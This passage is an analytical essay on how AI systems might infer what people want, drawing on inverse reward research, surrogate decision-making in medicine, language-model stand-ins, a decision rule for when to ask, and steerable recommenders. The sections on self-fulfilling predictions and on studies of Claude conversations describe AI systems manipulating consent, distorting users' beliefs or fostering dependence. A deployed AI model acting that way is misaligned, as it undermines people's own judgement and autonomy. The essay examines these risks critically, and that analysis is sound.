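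Their algorithm gives each feature of the room a weight, which is positive if the occupant wants it and negative if she doesn't. It assumes that she usually chooses actions that serve her wishes, and acts almost at random when little depends on the choice. For any set of weights $\theta$, it considers every history that could have led to the present state $s_0$ and adds up their probabilities:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

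It then looks for the weights that make the present state most likely, and adds them to the reward the designer specified.

Unlike an impact penalty, this method can recognise a change that people want. In one test, a toy train would stop unless the robot gave it a new battery. The occupant had already used one of her two batteries, and the train was still running. The algorithm inferred that she would rather have a running train than a spare battery, so the robot put in the second battery, although its instructions were only to reach a door. An agent penalised by relative reachability let the train stop, because its penalty counted using the battery as damage.

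The method failed when the vase was far from any route the occupant would have taken. She never had a chance to break it, so the robot could infer nothing about her wishes from its survival, and walked through it. Relative reachability protected this vase. The inference method protected it too when the researchers made the robot uncertain about where the occupant had started, because some of the histories the robot considered then passed near the vase.

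The experiments used gridworlds, hand-chosen features and a robot with a complete model of how its environment worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed some of these restrictions by training neural networks to simulate a person's actions backwards. From a single state, the algorithm could reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator.

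An assistant could apply the same reasoning to a calendar. If someone has had lunch with her sister every Sunday for ten years, the assistant has good evidence that it should leave Sundays alone. But dependence on a captivating AI is like the distant vase. Someone who has never met such an assistant hasn't avoided it, so her independence so far is little evidence of whether she would give it up. Shah and colleagues give a similar example. People want the air to contain oxygen, but the algorithm wouldn't infer this, because the air contains oxygen without any effort of theirs. An assistant may likewise fail to infer that someone wants to keep her ability to enjoy a quiet evening, if she has never had to protect it.

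The opposite mistake is to treat misfortune as a preference. In another test, the algorithm saw two apples in a basket and inferred that the occupant wanted apples. When it wrongly assumed she'd had a hundred steps to collect them, it concluded that she couldn't have wanted them much. By the same logic, a lonely man's empty calendar would be evidence that he doesn't want visitors, and the evidence would seem stronger the longer he had been lonely.

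### How well do relatives predict a patient's choices?

Simulation is the most ambitious of the three methods, and medicine has long relied on a human version of it. When a patient can't make decisions, doctors often ask a surrogate, usually a relative, what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test surrogates by describing an imagined illness to both people, then asking the patient to choose a treatment and the surrogate to predict that choice.

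*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had picked them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, the same review found 79% accuracy for decisions about the patient's current health but only 58% for scenarios involving dementia, the condition that changes a person most.

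The finding about discussion may not be settled. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, found a median agreement of 71% (range 33% to 100%). It includes a small 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. However, people who discuss these preferences may already know each other better.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, asked whether a computer could predict patients' choices as well as surrogates do. They proposed a predictor based on what people of similar age, education and background want in similar circumstances. The data didn't exist, so they tested a crude rule that gave the same answer for everyone in the same circumstances. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was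 at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule matched patients' choices in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates matched them in 78.4% of the same cases, which were easier to predict than average.

A rule that used no information about the individual had predicted patients' preferences as accurately as the people closest to them. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded that a refined version would probably beat surrogates, but acknowledged that families might have a claim to decide whether or not they predict best. Surrogates seem to agree that they have such a claim. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using a predictor, but they wanted to decide how it was used, and some worried that hospitals might use one to deny expensive care.

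### Language models as stand-ins for individuals

A newer proposal is to train a language model on one patient's emails, posts and other records, then use it to predict what the patient would choose. Marchegiani (2026) describes the aim as preserving autonomy by basing the prediction on the individual rather than on similar people.

There is little medical evidence so far. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* reports that GPT-4 predicted average choices with about 70% accuracy in earlier work, but leaves open whether it can capture differences between individuals.

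Survey research offers a better benchmark, because researchers can ask the same people twice. In 2024, Park and colleagues at Stanford interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then predicted each person's answers to a long social survey. Its predictions were correct about 69% of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their answers about 81% of the time, so the researchers reported the model's accuracy as 85% of the participants' own consistency.

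That is impressive for opinions in general, but much of it comes from knowing what most people say. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer descriptions of a person don't make a model faithful to that person, because the model largely reproduces the typical answer to each question. In one earlier study it lists, the middle half of the model's estimates were identical on questions where people's estimates varied widely. Such a model is most likely to be wrong about people whose wishes are unusual.

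Consistency can also be misleading, because a model can give steady answers without representing a person accurately. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) measured consistency on a scale where 1 means identical answers every time. Real people score 0.78 on average, while one model playing the same respondents 20 times scored 0.92. Yet simple classifiers could distinguish the synthetic respondents of 37 models from real people almost perfectly.

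### Why average accuracy is not enough

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, and surrogates predicted their answers. The study shows how good average accuracy can hide important errors.

| | Patient wants the drug | Patient refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts yes | 191 | 4 |
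| Surrogate predicts no | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right 96% of the time but identified only one of the five refusals. Someone who predicted "yes" for everybody would have been right 97.5% of the time. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The surrogates' kappa was 0.18. High accuracy and near-chance skill can occur together when nearly everyone makes the same choice, so the claim in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that surrogates are no more reliable than chance could be consistent with 68% accuracy.

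A system that changes people needs to recognise refusals, especially of rare, permanent changes. A feed can record millions of choices between clips, but few people have been asked whether they would accept a lasting change to their tastes. People who have already been through such a change may answer according to their new tastes. Medicine has the same difficulty. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* points out that there is no true answer to check a prediction against once a patient has lost capacity, and that people's preferences can change radically when they fall ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

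Poor agreement on a retest is useful information. If someone would accept a permanent change today but refuse it in two weeks, they have no stable answer for a model to predict, and a careful system would wait. A one-time prediction, even an accurate one, would hide their indecision.

### When does asking beat a 90% prediction?

Suppose a system believes with probability $p$ that someone would agree to a change. If they would in fact refuse, making the change does harm worth $L$ points. Asking costs them $c$ points of annoyance and delay, and for now assume that they answer correctly and that the system respects a refusal. Acting without asking loses $(1-p)L$ on average, so the system should ask when

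$$(1-p)L > c$$

Let $p$ be 90% and $c$ be one point. Choosing an unwelcome playlist might do two points of harm, so acting without asking loses 0.2 points on average. Asking loses one point, so the system should play the music without asking. Asking becomes better once a mistake would do more than ten points of harm.

In the thirty-day example, the woman's usual self values a captivating month at 120 points less than a supportive one, so a mistake does 120 points of harm. Acting on the prediction would lose 12 points on average, compared with 1 point for asking. The system should still ask at 99% confidence, when acting has an expected loss of 1.2 points. Acting is better only above about 99.2%. These figures understate the loss from a permanent change, since the harm continues after day 30.

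The system's confidence also has to match its accuracy on the kind of decision it is predicting. If one choice in ten is lasting, a system that is right about 95% of everyday choices and 45% of lasting ones would be right 90% of the time overall. With only a 45% chance of being right, its expected loss from captivating her would be 66 points. The harm also has to be measured by her considered judgement. A system that counted only enjoyment would score a mistaken prediction as a gain of 31 points and have no reason to ask her.

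### Predictions that make themselves true

A model that predicts what someone would consent to could also help to obtain that consent. If a system knows which description of a change a person would accept, it can make its prediction correct by choosing that description. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) makes a strong case for learning about individuals. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% want caveats, a model trained on the majority serves the other 40% badly. But the paper also lists psychological manipulation and value lock-in among the risks, and proposes to manage them by keeping personalisation within universal safety limits.

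Accuracy tests can miss this problem. If a company predicts that a user would welcome a change, makes the change and then asks whether they welcome it, everyone it has converted counts as a correct prediction. A fairer test would record the prediction first and have someone else ask people the system hasn't yet influenced, using neutral wording. That would show whether the system can predict consent, but it wouldn't stop the system from using what it has learned to influence people's answers later.

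### Telling a model to consider reflective endorsement

Some developers now ask language models to make this kind of prediction during ordinary conversations. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Under the constitution, people may rely on Claude, but whether that reliance is acceptable depends largely on whether they would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude should help them learn. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while helping them find other support in their life. The constitution also rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reason.

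What a user would consent to is a better target than what they approve of in the moment, and a wrong prediction about a piece of code is easy to fix. But the model often has only a few messages to go on, and even relatives who had known a patient for years were wrong about what the patient would want about a third of the time. A user who is becoming dependent may also show no sign of it in any single conversation.

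Tests of whether models meet this standard are indirect. HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, before the constitution, tests whether assistants encourage learning, leave important decisions to the user and avoid manipulating the user's values. Support for users' agency was low to moderate across models. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. In early 2026, Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but users rated conversations more favourably when the potential for distortion was greater. Neither study included a later follow-up on what users endorsed, which is what the standard is about.

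### Letting people choose

For many everyday decisions, a system could predict less and let people say what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a recommender that people can steer in plain language, with requests such as seeing no political content after eight in the evening. An ordinary feed scores each item by adding up signals such as the chance that the user will like it or comment on it. *CTRL-Rec* adds a term for the request:

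$$\text{score}(u, i, r) = \sum_k w_k f_k(u, i) + w_{\text{control}}\, v(u, i, r)$$

Each $f_k$ is one of the usual signals for user $u$ and item $i$, with weight $w_k$. The new term, $v(u, i, r)$, estimates how well the item satisfies the user's request $r$. The researchers had a language model judge how well films matched 220,000 simulated requests, then trained a smaller, faster model to imitate its judgements. In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, people felt more in control and more satisfied with their recommendations, and their engagement didn't fall.

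The system still predicts which films fit a request, but the user can see and correct its mistakes. She can state what she would want on reflection, so nobody has to guess. That is an advantage over simulation, although a study of 19 film enthusiasts can't show what would happen on a large feed. According to the paper, people rarely use the controls platforms already offer, and those controls often don't work.

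Much also depends on who sets $w_{\text{control}}$. Platforms usually choose such weights by comparing versions in live tests. A company that judged those tests by watch time might set the weight so low that requests had little effect. The researchers suggest that users could set the weight themselves.

A control like this works best for someone who already knows that their habits and wishes differ, and whose tastes the feed hasn't yet changed. Standing requests also help, because a request made on a calm morning still applies late at night. For the woman in the thirty-day example, the company would have to offer the control before the first captivating day, and make it hard enough to cancel that she couldn't easily switch it off once she had become dependent.
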